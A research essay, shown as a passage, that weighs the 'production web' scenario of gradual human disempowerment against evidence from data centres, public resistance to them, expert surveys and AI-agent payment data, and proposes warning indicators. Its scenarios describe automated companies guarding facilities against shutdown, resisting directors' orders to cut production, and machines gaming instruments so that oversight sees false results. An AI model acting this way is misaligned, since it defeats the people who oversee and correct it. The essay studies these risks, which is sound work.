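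Another remedy is to use recycled water. Google cools a data centre in Douglas County, Georgia, with treated waste water, which leaves more drinking water for residents. Data centres can also use cooling systems that evaporate little or no water, but these generally need more electricity, so in a town short of both water and power, easing one shortage can worsen the other.

### Land: farms lose little to the buildings themselves

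Meta is building one of the largest data centres in the United States on 2,250 acres of former farmland in Richland Parish, Louisiana. It plans at least 2 GW of computing there, or about 1,100 acres per gigawatt. Consumer Reports cites a forecast by Bloom Energy that US data centres' electricity demand will grow from 80 to 150 GW between 2025 and 2028. Bloom Energy sells on-site power systems, so it benefits if people expect a shortage.

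Even if the forecast proves right and every new site is as spacious as Meta's, the growth would take about 79,000 acres, or 0.01% of US farmland. The country lost about 20 million acres of farmland for all reasons between the 2017 and 2022 agricultural censuses. Data centres would take land at less than 1% of that pace.

Solar panels to power data centres would cover far more land than the data centres themselves. Supplying one gigawatt around the clock takes about four gigawatts of panels, plus storage. At six acres per megawatt, the panels alone would cover 24,000 acres. Meeting all the forecast growth with solar would take about 1.7 million acres, only 0.2% of US farmland.

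National acreage figures do not show how often a tenant farmer loses a field because the landowner sells to a developer.

### Air: the turbines in Memphis

In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI opened a data centre in south Memphis, Tennessee. The local grid could not yet supply enough power, so the company brought in gas turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents opponents of the project, counted as many as 35. The turbines stood near Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood that already had several industrial polluters. xAI ran them without air permits, arguing that they were temporary. In July 2025 the county health department issued a permit for 15 of them and set limits on their emissions.

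The evidence of harm is mixed. Researchers at the University of Tennessee found from satellite data that peak levels of nitrogen dioxide, which irritates the lungs, were 79% higher immediately around the data centre after it opened than before. People's average exposure may have risen much less, and other sources nearby emit the same gas. Tests that the city commissioned in June 2025 found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they covered, but they were brief and did not include ozone. None of this work measured whether more people became ill.

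Backup generators are a more common source of pollution because almost every large data centre has them, and most burn diesel. *The Unpaid Toll* (Han et al., 2024) estimates that the generators at Virginia's data centres impose public health costs of $220–300 million a year, assuming they emit 10% of what their permits allow. The estimate depends heavily on that assumption, since operators mostly run the generators for tests and in emergencies.

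Cutting off data centres during power shortages could make those emergencies more frequent. Charkoudian (2026), a Maryland state legislator, warns that data centres that are cut off will probably switch to diesel generators, many of them in or near places with polluted air. Households would keep their electricity, but people living beside the generators would breathe the exhaust. Regulators could prevent much of this pollution by requiring batteries or cleaner generators.

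Clean air is not bought and sold, so xAI could pollute it in Memphis without outbidding the neighbours, and it did so before it had a permit. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) concludes from a literature review that AI's environmental harm falls disproportionately on marginalised communities, while a few well-resourced organisations get most of the benefits. Memphis fits that description, but the review did not follow a systematic protocol, so it is weak evidence of how typical Memphis is.

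The effect on the climate is spread much more widely. Kay and colleagues estimate that by 2025 data centres were adding 5–16 million tons of carbon dioxide a month in the United States. The International Energy Agency expects data centres' emissions worldwide to reach about 350 million tonnes in 2035, or 2% of the electricity sector's total.

### Memory chips: consumers outbid directly

AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips. The International Energy Agency reported in April 2026 that a shortage had developed over the previous six months and expected it to last until at least the end of 2027.

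The shortage affects phones and laptops because manufacturers make their memory from the same silicon wafers as the high-bandwidth memory used for AI. Micron, one of the three big producers, has said that high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much wafer area as ordinary memory for the same amount of storage. If a factory moves 30% of its wafers from ordinary to high-bandwidth memory, it makes 30% less ordinary memory, and the high-bandwidth memory it gains replaces only about a third of the lost storage.

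In December 2025 Micron announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand so that it could supply larger customers in faster-growing markets. The same month Raspberry Pi, which makes small, cheap computers for hobbyists and schools, raised the price of its 16-gigabyte model from $120 to $145, citing memory costs.

Computer memory is the clearest example of data-centre operators outbidding households, since a manufacturer chose to sell to data centres rather than households. The main remedy is to build more memory factories, which takes years. A memory shortage is less harmful than a water shortage, because people can keep an old laptop for another year but need water every day.

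### How close the comparison is

People own and run these companies, which sell mostly to people or to businesses that serve people. The International Energy Agency reports that the main AI model providers' active users tripled and their revenue rose fivefold over the past year. It also says the companies can no longer pay for all their new data centres without outside investors. If customers stopped paying or investors lost confidence, construction and growth in electricity demand would slow. A production web whose firms could meet all their needs by trading with one another would not need these customers, and might not need the investors either.

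The people who lose out today have other protections. Households in the PJM region are paying perhaps $10 a month more because of capacity prices, which hurts a poor family but is far less severe than what happened to Bengal's labourers. Regulators can still cap the price of capacity and disconnect a data centre. Data centres are therefore poor evidence that people would lose their claims to the resources they need to live, or that nobody would intervene in time.

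Data centres are evidence of how quickly machine demand for electricity can outrun supply. In a grid region like PJM, a new power station may take five years to get a grid connection. In that time, demand that grows 17% a year, as it did for all data centres in 2025, slightly more than doubles. At the 50% growth rate of AI-focused centres, it rises nearly eightfold. If machine industry doubled every year, as Binder calculates it could with full automation and full reinvestment, its demand would rise 32-fold over the same five years. Robots might also build power stations and lines faster, but people could still take years to grant permits and settle disputes over who pays.

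## Whether governments and the public would step in

In the production-web stories, regulators and company directors object and the public eventually wants a shutdown, but none of them succeeds. How people have reacted to AI so far, and how long governments took to restrain earlier industries, give some idea of whether such complete failure is believable. Slow permits also give opponents time to stop a data centre from being built.

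### Scenarios without resistance

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that scenarios of gradual decline leave out much of what societies do when a technology threatens them. Jedlička criticises in particular Kulveit and colleagues' description of gradual disempowerment and a 2025 scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses.

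The feedback loops in both accounts all make the danger worse. For example, people who lose their jobs to machines also lose political influence, which makes it easier to replace more workers. Jedlička objects that feedback can also slow automation, which would happen if job losses led to strikes and strict new laws.

Jedlička describes several social mechanisms that could change how events unfold. One is interpretation, since people act on their beliefs about a technology, whether or not those beliefs are true. If customers think a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, workers might blame AI for layoffs that had other causes, and vote accordingly.

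Shared beliefs can lead people to organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to demand rules on AI. People whose income depends on a technology organise too. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", such as employees and suppliers of AI companies, opposing a movement of people who have lost work or independence.

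Early choices can also become hard to reverse. Britain settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks by law in 1846, when switching was already expensive. Laws and institutions differ between the United States, China and the European Union, so AI may spread at different speeds in each. People may grow attached to AI companions, or may resist machines that seem to restrict their freedom, a response psychologists call reactance.

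Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which reactions to expected AI become strong enough to redirect its development. This could happen before the AI exists, so predicting a disaster might help prevent it.

### How far this applies to the production web

Jedlička does not discuss the production web, and the main criticism applies less well to it because Critch's stories include resistance. The stories also include a kind of corrective feedback, but it protects automation because companies favour lenient countries over strict ones.

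The criticism does apply to how easily resistance fails in these stories. No union shuts down the power stations, and no party wins an election by promising to close the factories while there are still only a few.

Some of Jedlička's mechanisms would help the companies. People who are fond of their AI assistants might defend the firms that run them, and a country that built its hospitals around automated suppliers would find it hard to switch. Differences between countries could help either side. A strict country might keep its farmland, but its people would still breathe air polluted by factories across the border.

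The machine-breakers are good evidence that people resist automation, but not that they succeed in stopping it. Parliament made breaking stocking frames punishable by death in 1812, and the machines remained in use. Jedlička acknowledges that such revolts often had little lasting direct effect, that a government that suppresses one may end up stronger, and that a gradual decline could continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it. The paper argues for considering more possible futures but does not estimate how likely each one is.

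### What people have stopped so far

Opponents of data centres blocked or delayed at least $156 billion worth of US projects in 2025, according to Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE*. In the first three months of 2026, they blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion, according to its *Q1 2026* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 over the same three months. Data Center Watch sells reports on this opposition, and its totals combine cancelled projects with ones that developers may still build.

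On 3 November 2026, the day of the US midterm elections, voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot contests. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) lists five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoria among the measures that passed. In Wilmington, Ohio, voters refused four times to rezone residential land for industry. Nine of the 40 results were advisory, which leaves 31 that could bind a developer or local authority. About half of the contests were in Ohio, and such measures usually reach the ballot only where people are already upset, so the results are a poor guide to national opinion.

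States have been more cautious than towns about halting data centers. New York imposed the first statewide moratorium in July 2026. The governor's order halts new projects that need more than 50 megawatts while officials study their effects on the grid, water and air, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). The halt can last up to a year, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). Maine's legislators had approved a moratorium earlier that year, but the governor vetoed it. Proposals for statewide moratoriums in 14 states came from both parties, so opposition does not depend on which party wins an election.

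The federal government has shown that it can restrict a leading AI company with one order. On 12 June 2026 it suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. But the order was an export control that restricted who could use the models and did not limit how much companies could automate.

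Many other responses are not binding. In 2023, leading AI scientists and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but it did not commit them to any specific action. The proposed ban on superintelligence would bind companies only if it became law, and AI companies' calls for a slower pace do not oblige any of them to slow down. Anthropic's decision to withhold a Mythos model went further because it kept a product off the market, but a company can reverse a voluntary decision when a rival catches up.

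The binding measures on data centres mostly prevent new construction. A town that rejects a data centre may lose some tax revenue but keeps what it already had. In the production-web scenarios, people have to switch off factories that supply their food and electricity. The local refusals are therefore good evidence that people would act while there were few machines and the drawbacks were obvious, but little evidence of whether they would act once they depended on the machines.

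A refusal in one town may also just send the project to another. Companies are also suing over local restrictions and have had some early victories, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed*. These lawsuits are an example of the countermobilisation that Jedlička describes.

### Why people might act too late

A production web would offer benefits first, so it would initially seem more like a popular discount store than a data centre, whose neighbours first notice costs such as noise and higher electricity bills. In Critch and Russell's story, people don't notice the turning point because the change is too gradual.

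Shutting down automated companies can become dangerous even when they supply a fairly small share of what people need. Suppose human-run farms could raise their output by 20% within a year. If automated companies supplied 10% of a country's food, human-run farms could replace all of it, since their output would rise from 90% to 108% of the original supply. If automated companies supplied 60%, human-run farms could reach only 48% of the original supply. Without stored food or imports, a shutdown is safe only while the automated share is below about one-sixth, and few people would be alarmed at that level of dependence.

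A government could also intervene without closing the companies, by limiting how much water they take, taxing their land or putting new managers in charge. These measures would not cause a famine, but they would require inspectors who could understand what the companies were doing and police who could enforce the limits. In Critch's main story, the companies are both opaque and well defended.

Competition law would probably be little help, because American courts look mainly at harm to consumers. They would have little reason to break up companies that sold cheap goods, even if those companies were draining a river. But other laws don't depend on prices. Towns have used zoning to stop data centres, and environmental agencies can refuse permits. The consumer test therefore explains why the companies might grow very large, but not why nobody would limit their pollution.

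### How long earlier industries avoided regulation

Critch and Russell think an unchecked AI industry could fend off regulation as oil and tobacco companies did, but potentially much faster. The table shows how long governments took to respond to four dangers. The starting dates are partly a matter of judgement, since people had complained about London's smoke for centuries.

| Danger | Strong evidence or warning | Binding response | Years |
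|---|---|---|---|
| Coal smoke in London | Deadly smog, 1952 | Clean Air Act, 1956 | 4 |
| Chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | Chemists explain the damage, 1974 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 13 |
| Cigarettes in the United States | Studies link smoking to lung cancer, 1950 | Law requiring warning labels, 1965 | 15 |
| Cigarettes in the United States | The same studies, 1950 | Food and Drug Administration gains power over tobacco, 2009 | 59 |
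| Carbon dioxide | Scientific advisers warn the US president, 1965 | Kyoto Protocol sets limits for rich countries, 1997 | 32 |

Regulation eventually helped reduce smoking, as did public information. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, and little more than a tenth do now. Limits on carbon dioxide have achieved much less. Global emissions from fossil fuels are about two-thirds higher than in 1990.

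Governments responded quickly to London's smog and to ozone depletion, but they had advantages that a response to a production web might lack. The smog killed thousands of people within weeks, many of them close to Parliament, and households could burn smokeless fuel instead of coal. A small number of companies made most of the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and they could develop substitutes. Responses to smoking and fossil fuels were slower, partly because lung cancer takes decades to appear and almost every industry used fossil fuels. A production web that slowly dried up rivers while supplying most of people's goods would most closely resemble fossil fuels.

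How long people can wait to respond depends on how fast the machines multiply. If a small machine industry doubled every year and used up the spare fresh water in about ten years, a response as fast as the Clean Air Act would come in time, but one as slow as the Montreal Protocol would not. If it doubled only every 25 years, even a 59-year delay would leave time to act. Honest AI advice, which Shulman expected leaders to have, could shorten the delay by providing strong evidence earlier. It would help less against lobbying, since tobacco companies held off regulation long after the evidence was public.

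### What experts expect

Expert surveys have rarely asked about anything close to a production web. In August 2020, 75 of 135 invited researchers in AI safety and governance considered what would probably be responsible if AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The option closest to a production web was that AI systems had pursued easily measured goals instead of what people care about, causing humanity to permanently lose some influence over the future.

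The median estimates for the five named scenarios were between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. These probabilities assume that a catastrophe has happened. If the chance of any such catastrophe were 10%, a scenario with a 12.5% estimate would have an overall probability of only 1.25%. The typical respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Critch's essay appeared seven months later, so anyone who already had a production web in mind would probably have had to choose "other".

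Larger surveys usually ask about all the dangers of AI together. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. One version of the question asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Another version asked how likely the same outcome was to happen because people could not control advanced AI, and the median was 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause the outcome, so the higher median suggests that the wording strongly affected the answers.

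Both questions also combine very different outcomes, so someone who expected people to live comfortably without political power could give the same answer as someone who expected everyone to die of thirst. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises this kind of framing.

The choice of respondents matters at least as much. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50% when the audience at a Harvard event answered a similar question. Another 59 people at a 2026 meeting on existential risk gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. People who go to such events are probably more worried than most. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned. Reading that research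 might make them worry more, but they might also have skipped it because they weren't worried.

In a more recent survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about some of the dangers separately. The experts answered in three rounds in late 2025 and read one another's anonymous reasoning before revising their answers. They put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 from competition between AI developers or states at 16.6% if nobody took new precautions, and at 7% with practical, cost-effective ones. Even with such precautions, they put the chance of a catastrophe from AI's environmental harm at 12%.

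A "catastrophe" in this survey could mean more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion. That sum is smaller than the value of the data centre projects that opponents held up in early 2026, so these percentages are far from estimates of extinction. The survey also covered a race to release AI systems rather than competition for land between automated companies. Still, the answers suggest that these experts think intervention could do a good deal to address competition. They were mostly specialists in AI risk, and Saeri and colleagues warn that such specialists may be worse at estimating probabilities than experienced forecasters.

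In a survey on national security by the Institute for Security and Technology, 33% of respondents expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain it. That outcome is close to the last stage of the production-web story, but it could also result from a sudden takeover by one system. *Solving the Right Problem*, an ongoing review by the Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute, notes that the field has no consolidated overview of how AI might cause an existential catastrophe. Surveys would need to cover each route separately to provide a figure comparable with Critch's 50% for industrial dehumanization.

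In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely it was that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds. The median estimate was 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The experts also estimated the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2100. The median was 2% if AI progressed slowly until 2030 and 10% if it progressed rapidly.

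Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before so many people died. That seems more likely after a cyberattack or a factory explosion than after a slow fall in a river's level.

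## Warning signs the stories predict

To stop a production web in time, people would have to notice it before the resources they need ran down. A slow decline, such as a river dropping a few centimetres a year, is unlikely to prompt an emergency law. The stories describe several warning signs that would appear before the resources ran down.

### The signs in order

This order follows the main version of the story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. The detail about companies dropping board meetings comes from Critch's comments on the post.

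1. Early: companies stop having people review AI decisions, because review takes time.
2. Early: automated companies come to prefer automated suppliers and customers.
3. Middle: payments between these companies leave banks run by people.
4. Middle: auditors can no longer follow the transactions.
5. Middle: directors cannot say what their company is trying to achieve.
6. Late: companies guard their facilities so well that nobody can shut them down.
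7. Late: output keeps growing while the part that reaches people shrinks.
8. Late: farmland, drinking water and clean air decline.

The order differs in the other versions. In the fast version, the digital currency comes first, and work on guarded facilities starts before anyone receives a free house. In the version where banks automate themselves, payments stay in the banking system. Payments moving out of the banking system are therefore a weaker warning sign than trade among automated companies, which appears in every version.

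In the fast version, only well-connected executives and government agencies with surveillance powers notice how much of the economy the DAOs influence. Surveys of purchasing managers might therefore detect the change sooner than opinion polls.

### An indicator for each assumption

The table gives one measurement for each of the seven assumptions. Statistical agencies already publish some of these figures, but others would need new data.

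| Assumption | Worrying change | Data source | Innocent explanation | Reading against the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation | Workers receive a falling share of income in mining, power, construction and freight | National accounts by industry | High ore or fuel prices raise profits | The share holds steady for ten years after capable robots go on sale |
| Elimination of slower firms | Companies that spend little time reviewing AI decisions outgrow those that spend more | Software logs matched with company accounts | Well-run companies buy better software, which needs less checking | No gap in growth after several years |
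| A closed loop of supply | Automated companies sell a rising share of their output to one another | Sales-tax invoices, with a label for automated companies | Companies split into subsidiaries that invoice one another | Their sales rise and fall with household spending |
| Proceeds that stop reaching people | People consume a falling share of output | National accounts | An investment boom, a war or rising exports | The share recovers once the new factories open |
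| Growth large enough to strain human-critical resources | Industrial electricity use doubles faster | Energy agencies | Factories switch from gas to electricity | Doubling still takes 20 years in industries with hardly any workers |
| People losing their claims on those resources | Automated companies control more farmland and water rights | Land and water registries | Pension funds buy land through automated investment companies | Households and human-run farms keep their share |
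| No intervention in time | Human-run suppliers could replace less of the food and power that a shutdown would cut off | Emergency drills and stock records | Suppliers close spare capacity to save money | Regular drills restore supply within days |

The national labour share, the part of a country's income that goes to workers, would be a poor warning sign. Suppose heavy industry earns 10% of national income and pays half of that to its workers. If it dismissed all of them, a national labour share of 60% would fall only to 55%, although the industries a production web needs would have no workers left. On some measures the US share has fallen since about 2000, and economists disagree about whether automation, trade or the market power of large companies caused this.

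Few companies publish how much time people spend reviewing AI decisions. Anthropic's figure of about 50 transcripts read out of 100,000 flagged each week is a rare exception. Reviewing fewer decisions can also be sensible. Suppose a company used to check 100 of every 1,000 decisions and now checks five. If outside inspectors find that errors fell from 20 per 1,000 to one, the extra trust in the software is justified. If they still find 20, the company has accepted the same errors in exchange for speed, much as the boards in Critch's argument do.

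Sales between automated companies are the most direct evidence of a closed loop, but statistical agencies don't record which companies are automated. To do so, they would have to choose a threshold, such as fewer than one employee per $10 million of sales, and companies near it would have reasons to misreport.

### An investment boom or a closing loop

A fall in the share of output that people consume can easily be a false alarm. American households consumed about 70% of national output in 1940 and less than half in 1944, because the country was making weapons, and the share recovered after the war. Chinese households have consumed only around 40% for years, while the country has built a great deal and sold goods to people abroad.

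Here is an invented example of two economies that look identical for five years.

| | Now | Year 5, both | Year 10, boom | Year 10, closing loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 130 | 170 | 220 |
| Consumed by people | 80 | 85 | 135 | 95 |
| New machines and buildings | 20 | 45 | 35 | 125 |
| People's share | 80% | 65% | 79% | 43% |

In the boom, the new factories start selling to people and the share of output going to people recovers, whereas in the closing loop the factories mostly supply other factories. Few people would complain, because they still consume more in year 10 than they do now.

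Statisticians could tell the boom from the closing loop in year 5 by following the orders for new equipment. In the boom, perhaps 40 of the 45 units go into homes, power stations and factories that will serve people, compared with perhaps 10 in the closing loop. Statisticians can use input-output tables to trace steel through several industries to its final buyer, but the tables cover only existing trade, and a company might be wrong about who will buy from a factory it hasn't finished.

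A recession would provide a second test of whether companies still depend on human customers. Companies usually cut investment by a larger percentage than households cut spending, because they expect fewer customers. If household spending fell by 10% and equipment orders fell from 45 to 35, the companies would still depend on people. If orders stayed at 45, the money for them would be coming from somewhere else. The source could be a closed loop of companies buying from one another, but economists would first have to rule out an arms programme, a subsidy or very patient investors. Data centre construction would probably follow the usual pattern today, since it depends on paying users and outside investors.

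### How AI agents pay in late 2026

Payments are among the easiest signs to check, because many AI agents pay through blockchains, which are ledgers that anyone can read. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) describes four competing standards. Google's AP2 verifies that a user authorised an agent's purchase. ACP, from OpenAI and Stripe, lets people buy from shops inside a chat. MPP, from Stripe and Tempo, handles payments between machines. The most widely used is x402, which Coinbase introduced in May 2025.

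With x402, a program requests something from a server, such as current web data, and the server returns a price. The program signs a payment and repeats the request. An intermediary called a facilitator then records the payment on a blockchain and covers the network fee. No person approves the purchase. About 99.6% of the money moves in the stablecoin USDC, a digital token designed to keep the value of a dollar.

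Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, reports figures from the analysis company Chainalysis for x402 payments on Base, the blockchain that carries much of this traffic. In mid-2025 Base had carried only about 1,500 of them in all, but by the third quarter of 2026 the count had passed 138 million. More than 87% of the payments were for less than 10 cents. Developers also put agents to work much sooner. The median time between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days to 18 minutes.

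Most of these payments are not trade between independent parties. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, traced 136.7 million payments on Base over 280 days, worth $44.1 million. About 21% of the payments were fictitious, because a wallet paid itself or the money never left a group of linked wallets. Another 64% passed between linked wallets in groups that also sent some money elsewhere. Only 15% reached a party with no known link to the payer.

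Some linked wallets may belong to a company that manages agents for real customers, so their payments could reflect genuine demand. Ling and colleagues therefore estimate independent trade as a range, from the $188,000 that reached a service they could name to the $20.3 million that was not provably fictitious. They also estimate that anyone could reproduce the entire count of payments for about $356,000 in network fees, which the facilitators would pay. The number of payments is therefore a very poor measure of how much agents trade.

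Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) starts from a far larger total because it counts every payment made with the same technical method. One contract that moves money between blockchains accounts for 88% of the August total.

| Count | Coverage | Total | What remains after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | $44.1 million | $0.19–20.3 million of independent trade |
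| Hodge | Three blockchains, since May 2025 | $52.7 million | $25.6 million of likely commerce, of which 0.6–7.5% looks like AI agents |
| Bitquery | Five blockchains, August 2026 | $2.59 billion | $317 million without the one large contract, most of it still unrelated to agents |

Hodge's percentages amount to between $150,000 and $1.9 million. The lower figure may be too low, because the test counts a program that always pays the same price as a simple script, and many real agents use a single service. But even $20.3 million in 280 days is about $26 million a year, less than a millionth of US output.

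Some of the trade seems to last. Of the 95 sellers on Base with at least 1,000 payments in July, 97% were still trading in August. Across all sellers, though, the median earned only $2.50 in August, and fewer than 6% of those active in July took any payment the next month.

Ling and colleagues also examined who pays whom, which can help detect a closed loop. In a production web, a mine would pay a power station, which would pay a robot factory, which would pay the mine. On Base, money mostly flows one way, from many payers to a few sellers. The network scores 0.025 on a scale where 0 means two-way payment relationships are no more common than chance would produce and 1 means every payment relationship runs both ways. The largest sellers share almost no customers.

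In the same data, four groups of wallets moved $779,000 without any of it reaching an outsider, but this was only operators circulating their own money. A closed loop of payments would therefore be alarming only if it were matched by deliveries, such as tonnes of steel or megawatt-hours of electricity.

In the main story, digital currencies leave auditors without a paper trail. With USDC, auditors can see every payment but often can't tell who controls a wallet, or whether an AI or a simple script is paying. People also keep some control over the money, because Circle, the company that issues USDC, can freeze it in a particular wallet.

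Banks and card companies are joining in rather than losing the business. Visa and Mastercard belong to the foundation that oversees x402. *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reports that agents still make few purchases through Visa, though payments between businesses look promising. Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production in October and expected the number to double within months (PYMNTS, *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce*, 2026). This is closest to the version of the story in which banks automate themselves, so it is only mildly reassuring that payments remain with familiar institutions.

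What those institutions allow matters more. PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes card networks competing to decide what purchasing software may do. Amazon's cloud business has added budget and time limits to agent payments, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* (2026). An owner who sets a $50 limit can lose no more than $50, even without checking any purchases. If owners kept raising the limits and still checked nothing, that would be closer to the first sign on the list.

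### Attempts to measure human influence

Nobody seems to have published a running index of human influence over the economy, but there are several proposals. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of output separately from the shares of labour and capital. They also suggest tracking how much AI systems spend without supervision and what fraction of major corporate decisions AI makes. They acknowledge that these measures lack a reference point. Researchers don't know at what level people lose control, so if AI made 30% of a company's major decisions, nobody could say whether that was safe.

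In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) recommend tracking how many people belong to "decisive coalitions", groups whose agreement is enough to settle a matter. Suppose a lending committee needs three of its five votes to approve a loan. If AI systems hold three votes, the two people still attend every meeting but can no longer block a loan that the AI systems all support. A headcount would not show this, since people still make up 40% of the committee. Moon and Boudreaux also recommend testing whether an organisation could return decisions to people, which requires keeping staff who know how to make them.

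*The AI Power Disparity Index* sets out a framework for measuring how much power different groups have to shape AI. It covers only the first of the ten steps that a standard handbook recommends for building an index, so it has no measurements yet. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) uses real data on AI investment, adoption by companies, robots, energy for computing and changes in employment. These figures show that machines are spreading, but not whether their output reaches people.

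Welfare measures could be misleading. *GAGI* (2026) proposes an index for judging whether people share in the gains from automation. It adjusts output per person for prices and multiplies it by one minus the Gini coefficient, so inequality lowers the score. In the invented closing loop, output rises from 100 to 220 in ten years. If population, prices and measured inequality stayed the same, the index would rise by 120%, even though people's consumption rises by only 19%, because the index counts factories that build other factories as part of everyone's prosperity. *The Human Utility Factor* (2026) proposes another welfare measure for governing AI, and any such measure could look excellent for most of the story.

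### When good news is part of the prediction

In Critch and Russell's version, the average quality of life improves in almost every country before anything goes wrong. Ordinary economic growth would also bring cheap goods and rising incomes, so they are not evidence for or against the story.

An observation is evidence for or against the production-web story only if its likelihood depends on whether the story is true. Suppose someone gives the story a 10% chance and thinks living standards are 95% likely to rise over the next decade whether or not it is true. If living standards do rise, that person should still give the story a 10% chance.

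Suppose a recession comes after automation is well advanced. This person thinks that if the story is true, there is a 60% chance that automated companies would keep investing through the recession, and if it is false, a 10% chance. If the companies do keep investing, the odds that the story is true rise from 1:9 to 6:9, or a 40% chance. If they cut back as usual, the chance falls to about 5%. The percentages are invented, but they show how evidence could count against the story long before anyone runs short of water.

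Unless forecasters write down dates, someone who believes the story could excuse every missing sign by saying that it is too early. Critch placed most of the danger of industrial dehumanization between 2030 and 2040. If mines, power stations and building companies still paid workers about the same share of their income in 2035 as they do now, that forecast would look wrong. The same evidence would count less against a slower version, such as one that began after Lee's median of 50 years for machine self-sufficiency.

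A fall in human review can help distinguish ordinary progress from harmful competitive pressure if inspectors measure errors at the same time. A fall in both would fit ordinary progress, but if errors stayed level, that would suggest competition is forcing companies to accept mistakes. Stronger evidence would be directors saying they wanted more review but could not add it while their rivals went without.

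A preference for automated suppliers is harder to interpret, because any sensible buyer likes a quick answer. Researchers could give purchasing software two identical quotes for goods needed in six months, with the human-run supplier's quote arriving a day after the automated supplier's. The delay wouldn't matter to the buyer. If the software treated the two suppliers equally, human-run firms could survive among automated ones for longer than the stories suggest. The simulated shopping agents favoured the first offer, which is a reason to run this test on real purchasing systems.

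Directors could also test whether they still control a company by ordering a change that reduces production, such as taking 20% less water from a river. They would still be in control if the company complied within a month, but not if it argued, delayed or found water elsewhere, even if its profits and customer ratings were excellent. The AI-run shops and websites tried so far are too small and too dependent on people for this test to be useful, but it could be useful at a large automated mine.

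Such a test could fail as in Christiano's alternative story, where machines learn to make every instrument show good results. Directors who relied on the company's own report might see a 20% cut that never happened. An inspector with a separate flow meter in the river would be more likely to find out.
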